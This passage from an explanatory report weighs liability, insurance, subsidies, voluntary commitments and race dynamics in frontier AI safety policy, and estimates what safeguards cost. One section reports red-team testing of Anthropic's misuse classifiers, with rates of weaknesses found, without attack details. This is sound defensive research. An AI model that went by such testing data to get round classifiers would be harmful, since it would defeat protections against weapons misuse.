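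In Tsoy's model of an AI supplier and its business customers, a minimum safety standard for the customers never reduces the supplier's investment in safety, so the rule does not backfire. The model differs from that of Laufer and colleagues in several assumptions. Laufer and colleagues prove their results for a single specialist, while Tsoy's supplier has several competing customers. Tsoy also bases the benefit of extra safety training on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows, and assumes that the cost of training rises in proportion to the data. Finally, the companies negotiate the supplier's fee after the supplier has invested in safety, so a supplier that leaves more of the safety work to its customers cannot charge them as much.

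A variation on the illustration suggests that changing when the fee is negotiated may be enough to remove the backfire. Suppose the two companies negotiate after the general developer has set its safety level, a, and split the revenue equally after deducting the specialist's safety costs. Without rules, the general developer still sets a = 0.25, but the specialist now raises safety to 0.75. If the law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.70, the general developer's profit would fall from 0.1875 to 0.105 if it spent nothing, because it would bear half the specialist's extra cost. It therefore keeps investing, and safety stays at 0.75. A floor of 0.90 would lead the general developer to raise its own level to 0.30.

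A weak safety floor for specialists may therefore backfire under some contracts between AI companies but not others. A general developer has more reason to leave safety to the specialist if it receives a fixed share of revenue than if it negotiates its fee after the model is ready. Neither paper uses data from real firms. To test the prediction, researchers would need to know how general developers changed their own safety spending after a law applied only to the companies that adapt their models.

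## The case for making safety pay through liability, insurance and subsidy

In both supply-chain models, a general developer's spending on safety depends on how the companies share the cost. Many economists would therefore change who pays for harm or for preventing it, rather than order a developer to take particular measures.

The best argument for these financial measures is that a legal duty does not provide money. A company that loses funding for a required test may skip it and hope that no one checks, and a bankrupt company cannot pay a fine. A bond or an insurance premium makes the company pay towards possible harm before it happens, while a subsidy or reward helps pay for the safety measure itself.

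### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when firms know more than officials about their risks, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. It also costs less to run, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check many firms that would never have caused an accident. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for all the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, as may happen when the harm is thinly spread, takes years to appear or has several possible causes. Shavell concluded that controlling risk generally takes some of both.

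Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which strengthens the case for liability. But the worst harms could exceed what a developer owns, which weakens it.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a firm worth 100 has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that does harm of 1,000, and a safety measure costing 10 would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The measure would reduce expected harm by 40, four times its cost. But the firm can lose no more than 100, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only 4, and it skips the measure. Doubling the damages to 2,000 would not change the firm's decision.

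Such a firm is called judgment-proof. It has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because the policy would mostly protect other people. Compulsory insurance gives it a reason to adopt the safety measure. If a policy covers the full 1,000 and the insurer charges the expected loss, the premium is 50 without the measure and 10 with it, so the firm saves 40 by spending 10. Even a policy for 200 would be enough, because the premium would fall by 8 and the firm would also be less likely to lose its own 100, which is worth another 4.

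Insurance rewards safety only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the safety measure. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to prevent the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Firms that cannot afford the premium have to close, as many did in Texas.

### Texas oil producers and the bond rule

Oil producers are supposed to plug a well when they have finished with it. If a producer goes out of business first, it leaves an orphan well, and the state may have to pay to plug it. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every oil and gas producer post a bond, which guarantees money for clean-up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price of the bond based on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

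Each producer became subject to the rule when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The table, based on Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, shows the share of producers that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

| Size of producer | 2001, before the rule | 2002, as the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
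| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Environmental damage fell too. Producers that left the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

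The evidence that the rule drove small producers out is strong. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule applied to them, and exits in neighbouring Louisiana did not jump at the same time. The environmental results rely more on comparing Texas before and after the law. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 per cent. Texas also changed other oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002, but these changes were mostly procedural and unlikely to explain the improvement.

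The rule made some producers more careful and drove out the small producers with the worst environmental records. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better records. The output that disappeared was expensive to produce and may have done more harm than good. A fine imposed after an accident could not have had this effect on a producer that expected to be bankrupt by then.

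A bond can also drive out careful firms. The guarantor has to investigate each producer and charges for doing so, and that fee may make the bond cost more than the damage it is likely to cover.

The rule did not end the problem either. By April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Some owners may be exploiting the rules. The campaign group Commission Shift objects that a company can put off plugging a well indefinitely by pumping a token amount of oil from it.

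The size of the bond matters as well. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that cleaning up ageing wells would cost governments an estimated $151.3 billion, and that too little money is available to do it. Large companies can also pass the liability on. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that they tend to transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. If bonds are too small, the buyer may be as judgment-proof as the producers that left in 2002.

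### A reward for testing drugs in children

Doctors often give children drugs that companies have tested only in adults. In 1997 Congress offered companies six extra months of protection from generic competition if they chose to carry out the studies in children that the FDA requested. In 2003 Congress also required companies to study many new drugs in children, although the FDA can let them do so after the drugs go on sale.

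The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed the reward in *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007). Between 2002 and 2005, companies accepted 173 of the FDA's 214 requests about drugs still on patent. By the end of 2005 they had finished the work for 59, and the rest was under way.

In *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (2019), Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues examined the legal requirement. For drugs approved between 2007 and 2014, the FDA required 222 pediatric studies after approval, and companies had completed 75 of them.

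Both completion rates are about a third, so the raw figures do not show that a reward gets more studies finished. However, companies had at most four years to complete the rewarded studies and typically almost seven for the required ones. The counts also differ, because one FDA request can cover several studies. The programmes overlap, since a company can sometimes earn the reward for a study that the law requires.

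Older drugs provide better evidence that money mattered. Once a drug's patent has expired, six more months of protection are worth little or nothing. GAO found that companies accepted only one of 16 requests to study such drugs. When a company refused to study a drug still on patent, the FDA could refer the work to a foundation that depended on donations. The FDA had referred nine drugs by the end of 2005, and the foundation had not funded any of the studies.

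The extra market exclusivity that companies earn for studying a drug in children can be badly matched to the cost of the study. In *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007), Li, Eisenstein and colleagues estimated that companies' returns on nine drugs ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million. The value of the exclusivity depends mainly on a drug's sales to adults, not on how much children need the study. Patients and insurers pay for it through higher prices while cheaper generics are delayed.

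### Carbon capture when the money stops

Carbon capture equipment removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. It is expensive to build, uses some of the plant's energy, and earns the owner little unless someone pays for the captured gas.

The British government set aside £1 billion for the first large plants but withdrew the money in November 2015, while two projects were still competing for it. One was at a gas power station in Peterhead, Scotland, the other was a planned coal plant in Yorkshire, and neither went ahead.

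GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) found that the US Department of Energy had spent about $684 million on eight projects at coal plants, only one of which, Petra Nova in Texas, ever operated. Petra Nova used its captured carbon dioxide to push more oil out of an old field. Its owners stopped capturing carbon in 2020, when the oil price collapsed, and capture resumed in 2023. Grants had helped to build the project but did not guarantee it an income afterwards.

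A legal requirement would not have supplied that income either. In 2015 the EPA set an emissions limit for new US coal plants that in practice required partial carbon capture. The agency expected little effect, because power companies were already choosing gas plants and wind farms instead. A one-off grant or an order to install equipment may not be enough for a measure that costs money every year.

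### Insurance for frontier developers

Frontier developers have little insurance against catastrophe. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, their existing policies probably cover most small harms, such as losses from a chatbot's false answers. But the policies exclude nuclear and radiological harm, war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

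Trout asks which developers could survive a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they were losing money and might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

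The paper therefore finds that the richest developers are not judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability, but it does not show this for the whole industry. The start-ups' finances also change quickly. A $1 trillion catastrophe would cost more than the net assets of any of these companies, so even the largest would be judgment-proof, like Shavell's firm.

Trout expects insurance to do more about other problems. Developers in a race may neglect rare disasters, and an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. US nuclear operators learned this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A mutual insurer owned by the operators now covers only the institute's members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Safety improved substantially, but insurance did not achieve this alone, because federal regulators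 could still revoke a plant's licence. Operators had also carried liability insurance before 1979, and it did not prevent the accident.

A weak insurance requirement might change very little. If the law required about $100 million of cover and let companies choose any insurer, the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout instead proposes requiring a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an outside insurer.

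Few insurers would want to sell this insurance. After talking to some of them, Trout expects premiums of 6 to 10 per cent a year for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and thinks insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. The government would have to push developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurance companies to share the risk. At a 10 per cent premium, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year.

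Insurers would also find the risk hard to price. They have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. But they suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long pandemic lockdowns, and then raised prices or withdrew cover.

Based on the record of cyber insurance, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. If careful and careless developers pay the same premium, it gives neither a reason to improve. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover unless a developer adopts specific protections, as cyber insurers already do by requiring a second proof of identity at login. Even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's business would make rapid expansion more expensive.

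Insurance also has the same weaknesses as liability law. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does. A single insurer for all frontier developers could then limit its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless, removes that incentive. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss.

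### Developers who underestimate the danger

A developer that could pay for any harm may still take too much risk if it underestimates the chance of harm. Suppose it would earn 60 by releasing a model that might cause harm of 1,000. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent, so the expected harm is 100, which is more than the developer would earn. The developer puts the chance at 2 per cent, so it expects to pay 20 and releases the model.

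*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this problem with two periods, a possible trial and then a full release. In the model, charging the developer for the harm that actually occurs leads to the best outcome if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic than society.

The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the harm it expects, which is 100 in the example. That can stop a harmful full release, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial because it expects more from a successful one. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and developers could reduce their charges by pretending to be more worried than they are.

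Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend something closer to drug approval. The regulator either allows a full release or limits the developer to a trial with a set number of users. It then uses the results to approve the model or order its withdrawal. In their analysis, this achieves the best possible outcome, but they judge outcomes by society's beliefs about the risk and assume that the regulator shares them. A regulator that was too pessimistic would keep useful models off the market. They also assume that withdrawal ends the harm, which would not be true if users had already downloaded copies of the model.

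In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) favoured liability more. They found that regulatory approval alone was not enough, because developers would still create algorithms that were too risky. If testing was cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. That version did not allow for developers who were more optimistic than everyone else, so how far governments can rely on liability depends partly on whether developers judge the danger correctly. Under both recommended policies, the law can require developers to test.

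### Paying developers to do more

Unlike liability, subsidies do not require proof of who caused a harm. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes tax credits for safety research, tax relief for customers who buy certified models, priority in government purchasing and a presidential medal. He thinks such incentives are more likely to be adopted in Washington than new restrictions, and that the research they pay for would help officials write better rules later.

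The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded work on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases won approval in the following decades. Arbel accepts that leading AI developers already have plenty of money, but the credit is meant to influence where research directors assign additional engineers and chips. OpenAI, for example, promised a safety team 20 per cent of its computing power and gave it 1 or 2 per cent. A gap that large suggests that a modest credit might not be enough.

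Arbel's evidence for prestige is weaker. He cites an OSHA programme that lets workplaces fly a special flag if they meet its standards, and reports that their injury rates are about 50 per cent below industry averages. But workplaces volunteer for the programme and need a good safety record to qualify, so much of the gap may have existed before they joined.

Subsidies also pay for work that developers would do anyway. If a developer spends 100 a year on safety research and a 20 per cent tax credit leads it to spend 110, the government pays 22 for 10 of extra research. Limiting the credit to spending above the previous year's level would reduce the cost to 2, but the developer could claim more by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research. Officials would find this hard to detect, because models often do better on safety tests just by becoming more capable. Arbel answers that developers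 already have every reason to fund capability research and would gain little by diverting a modest subsidy to it, but developers can relabel work without diverting anything.

A subsidy can be smaller if the law also requires the measure. In the earlier example of the compliance condition, a measure cost 10 and was worth 8 to the developer, of which 4 came from avoiding the expected penalty. A subsidy of 2 would be enough to make the developer comply, whereas the government would have to pay 6 without the legal duty.

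## What developers do without a legal duty, and how competition affects it

A legal duty or a subsidy adds little if developers would pay for a safety measure anyway. People who disagree about AI regulation often disagree about how likely developers are to do so. Chemical companies have run voluntary safety programmes for much longer than AI developers have, so researchers have had time to measure the results.

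### Voluntary programmes in the chemical industry

By the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster, polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole. In 1989 the main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes covering more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes told companies to keep reducing their waste but let each one decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it.

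*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction even if the programme had contributed nothing.

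Companies that volunteer for a programme usually differ from those that stay out, which economists call selection. Selection can make a programme look more effective than it is, if companies join when they already plan to close a dirty plant, or less effective, if heavy polluters join because membership makes them look responsible. King and Lenox found that companies with unusually high pollution for their size and line of business were more likely to join. When they compared each company only with its own record over time, the gap between members and non-members was too small to distinguish from zero. That test provides little evidence about the founding members, because it relies on companies that joined or left later. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

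*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed selection more directly, with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Conditions at a company's other plants can influence whether it joins Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the differences in membership that these conditions explain to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, pressure on one plant led the company to move dirty production to another.

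In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by roughly 70 per cent, a much more favourable result than for pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so the private benefit B in the compliance condition is larger for preventing accidents. A voluntary code may help a company do what is already in its interest, but it is less useful when most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

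The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies met the 50 per cent target a year early, but it is disputed whether the programme caused the fall. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), some researchers find voluntary programmes quite effective and others find them useless or even counterproductive. Much of the fall in the 33/50 chemicals came before the programme began in 1991, and the law separately required companies to phase out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

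King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective self-regulation programmes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often on outside checks. US nuclear operators faced both.

### When a race rewards unsafe development

AI developers also compete to be first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for one large prize, such as market dominance. Each developer can work safely, or skip safety measures and go s times as fast. A developer that skips them has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. If the race is short, the prize outweighs any income along the way, so only speed and risk matter.

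In this example, two safe developers split a prize of 100, so each gets 50. An unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast and wins the whole prize against a safe rival. Because the model measures earnings per unit of time, finishing sooner raises the prize's value to 150. Two unsafe developers split the 150. The table shows average earnings after accounting for disasters.

| Chance of disaster if unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
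|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 | Makes developers worse off |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 | Makes developers better off |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 | None, since safe development spreads anyway |

In the model, when the risk is 60 per cent, each developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but if both are unsafe, each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would earn if both were safe. A rule requiring both to be safe would therefore benefit both. At 20 per cent, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so the same rule would reduce their earnings. At 90 per cent, if half of a developer's rivals are safe, it earns an average of 25 by being safe and 11.25 by being unsafe. Developers in the model copy whoever earns more, so safety becomes the norm.

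In general, developers are better off if they all develop safely when r > 1 − 1/s, and safe development spreads without a rule when r > 1 − 1/(3s). Regulation helps only when r is between these two values, which are 33 and 78 per cent when s is 1.5.

The model includes only developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also killed people outside the industry, a safety rule would be worthwhile at risks below 33 per cent. The upper boundary would not change, because harm to outsiders does not affect what developers choose. A regulator would also need to know the risk, which nobody can yet measure well for frontier AI.

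A later model, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), avoids the need for that knowledge. Developers can pledge to work safely, and only those that break their pledge are penalized. A developer willing to pledge works safely if its rival also pledges, and races otherwise. In the model, penalizing only broken pledges gave better results than punishing all unsafe development, because it left developers free to take risks when the danger was low. SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks is somewhat similar.

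Developers can also show restraint without facing any penalty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of safety research. In one stable outcome, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. But both firms racing can also be a stable outcome, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

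In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired up participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They had predicted that participants would choose unsafe development less often when their maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, though it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes, so the results only suggest how companies might behave.

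### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Breaking the commitments carried no penalty, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

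Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before that cutoff.

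The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Strong security is expensive and customers hardly notice it, so one would expect companies to neglect it. But companies also have good reason to keep their defences secret, and Wang and colleagues gave no credit for undisclosed measures. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models. The low scores therefore show that the public could not verify the promise, not that 11 companies broke it. The study also does not show what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

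OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. It set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team received only the 1 or 2 per cent mentioned earlier. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

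OpenAI had not said when within the four years it would provide the computing power, so a breach would have been hard to prove even in May 2024. The team depended on unreliable funding, and OpenAI could earn money by using the same chips elsewhere in the company. No outsider could make OpenAI keep the promise.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that adoption of its measures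 may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

For a single company, a clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release can be reasonable. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, blocking the same help in one's own model prevents little harm and loses customers. But if several companies adopt the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards, with each judging for itself whether the release justified doing so.

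Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy required specific protections before the company could release a model that crossed a danger threshold, and it delayed at least one release. In February 2025, safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the launch for almost a week of tests, which found the model less dangerous than feared.

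That policy, too, had an exception if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the government to act. The February 2026 revision went further by separating the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. A week's delay is a small burden compared with the most demanding measures, so the Claude 3.7 episode does not show that Anthropic would have kept to the stricter policy once it became very burdensome.

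### A delay that no law required

The best evidence that a developer will voluntarily accept a larger cost also comes from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the aims as better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model acts as people intend. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

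The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to areas such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Earlier that year, it had held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

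Outsiders cannot check most of this. TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. However, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. This disclosure duty, though unrelated to AI safety, makes the voluntary delay more believable.

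The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, but they did not treat it as a disaster. Caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei says that many recruits join because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then often become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff can therefore raise safety standards, at least for practices that recruits can see.

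Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the training delay will have little effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Much of the progress is not lost because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate does not account for better security, one of the delay's main purposes. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the model, six weeks spent protecting it could matter a great deal.

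Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect if the company continues it while AI is speeding up AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

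### What a common rule would add

Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These delays are several times those he expects from a 14-day wait. A law would also cover developers that would never have volunteered. If it required safeguards too, the clauses about careless rivals would be less likely to take effect, because rivals could not lawfully release the models that trigger them.

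In Gan's model, competition for commercial leadership accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing if full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and about 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. The rest arises because each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. A rule that applies to all developers addresses both causes only if it limits the speed of development. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, provides for safety audits but leaves developers free to race.

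A US law would not bind developers in China, so in the race model, American companies could become the safe developer that ends up with nothing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, for example by training on the outputs of US models. If American companies released their models later, Chinese developers would have less to copy. A limit on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

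Lifland is less hopeful, mainly because he thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. The two positions are compatible for a delay of a few months, which a national law might achieve without giving up the lead. If the delay lasted several years, Chinese developers could catch up and release the dangerous model themselves, and the US law would have changed who built it and when.

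## What frontier AI safety measures cost, and whether regulation makes them cheaper

Whether a law can get developers to adopt a safety measure depends heavily on what the measure costs them. A filter that blocks dangerous answers may need about 1 per cent more computing power, while a week's delay to a new model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The costs fall into six kinds: safeguards that run with the model, evaluation, outside review, security, capability withheld from customers, and delay. Most published figures cover only part of the cost.

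### Safeguards that run with the model

The best cost data are for misuse classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers that would help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its classifiers. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second adds about 1 per cent to computing power and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

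Checking conversations in two stages saves computation. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, screens every conversation. It reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with three others, using testers who tried to break each one.

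| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

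On a like-for-like basis, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 per cent of requests under the older design to 0.05 per cent. Anthropic describes the drop as 87 per cent, measured from an earlier figure of 0.38 per cent. That figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that an increase of that size was not statistically significant. The fall in computing cost is much larger and better supported, but the 1 per cent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add proportionately more to the cost of running a small one.

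These figures leave out the researchers' time. They also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and blocking help with hacking as well might raise them. An average refusal rate can also hide differences between users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may have more harmless requests refused than other users.

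A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, which is a one-time expense. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power used for training, and a weaker filter added 0.61 per cent. These figures exclude the work of deciding what to remove and any useful knowledge the model loses.

### Evaluation and outside review

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final classifier design. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost about $350,000. This figure excludes the cost of computing power and of the staff who designed the tests, and it covers testing only one safeguard against one group of dangers.

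The most detailed estimate for a whole model is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, it put internal evaluation at about €644,000, outside evaluation at €410,000, and documentation and quality management at €360,000. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07 per cent of the estimated €2 billion investment in such a model. For a model trained with a hundredth as many operations, the total is €824,000, or 1.34 per cent of a much smaller investment.

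The percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of a 10^26 training run at roughly $100 million in 2023. The same compliance bill would be about 1.5 per cent of that, some 20 times higher but still small.

The cost of outside review is partly a guess, because academics and non-profit groups did most of this work in 2023 and did not charge market rates. The Future Society's estimate includes a second outside evaluation for a model that fails its first, but not the work of fixing the model in between. The estimate therefore covers roughly what it would cost to comply with a duty to assess models. A duty to mitigate the risks found could cost far more if the evaluation revealed a serious problem.

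Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats earlier estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, or up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost. These estimates are not specific to frontier models. A €400,000 bill would be about 17 per cent of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.02 per cent of a €2 billion one.

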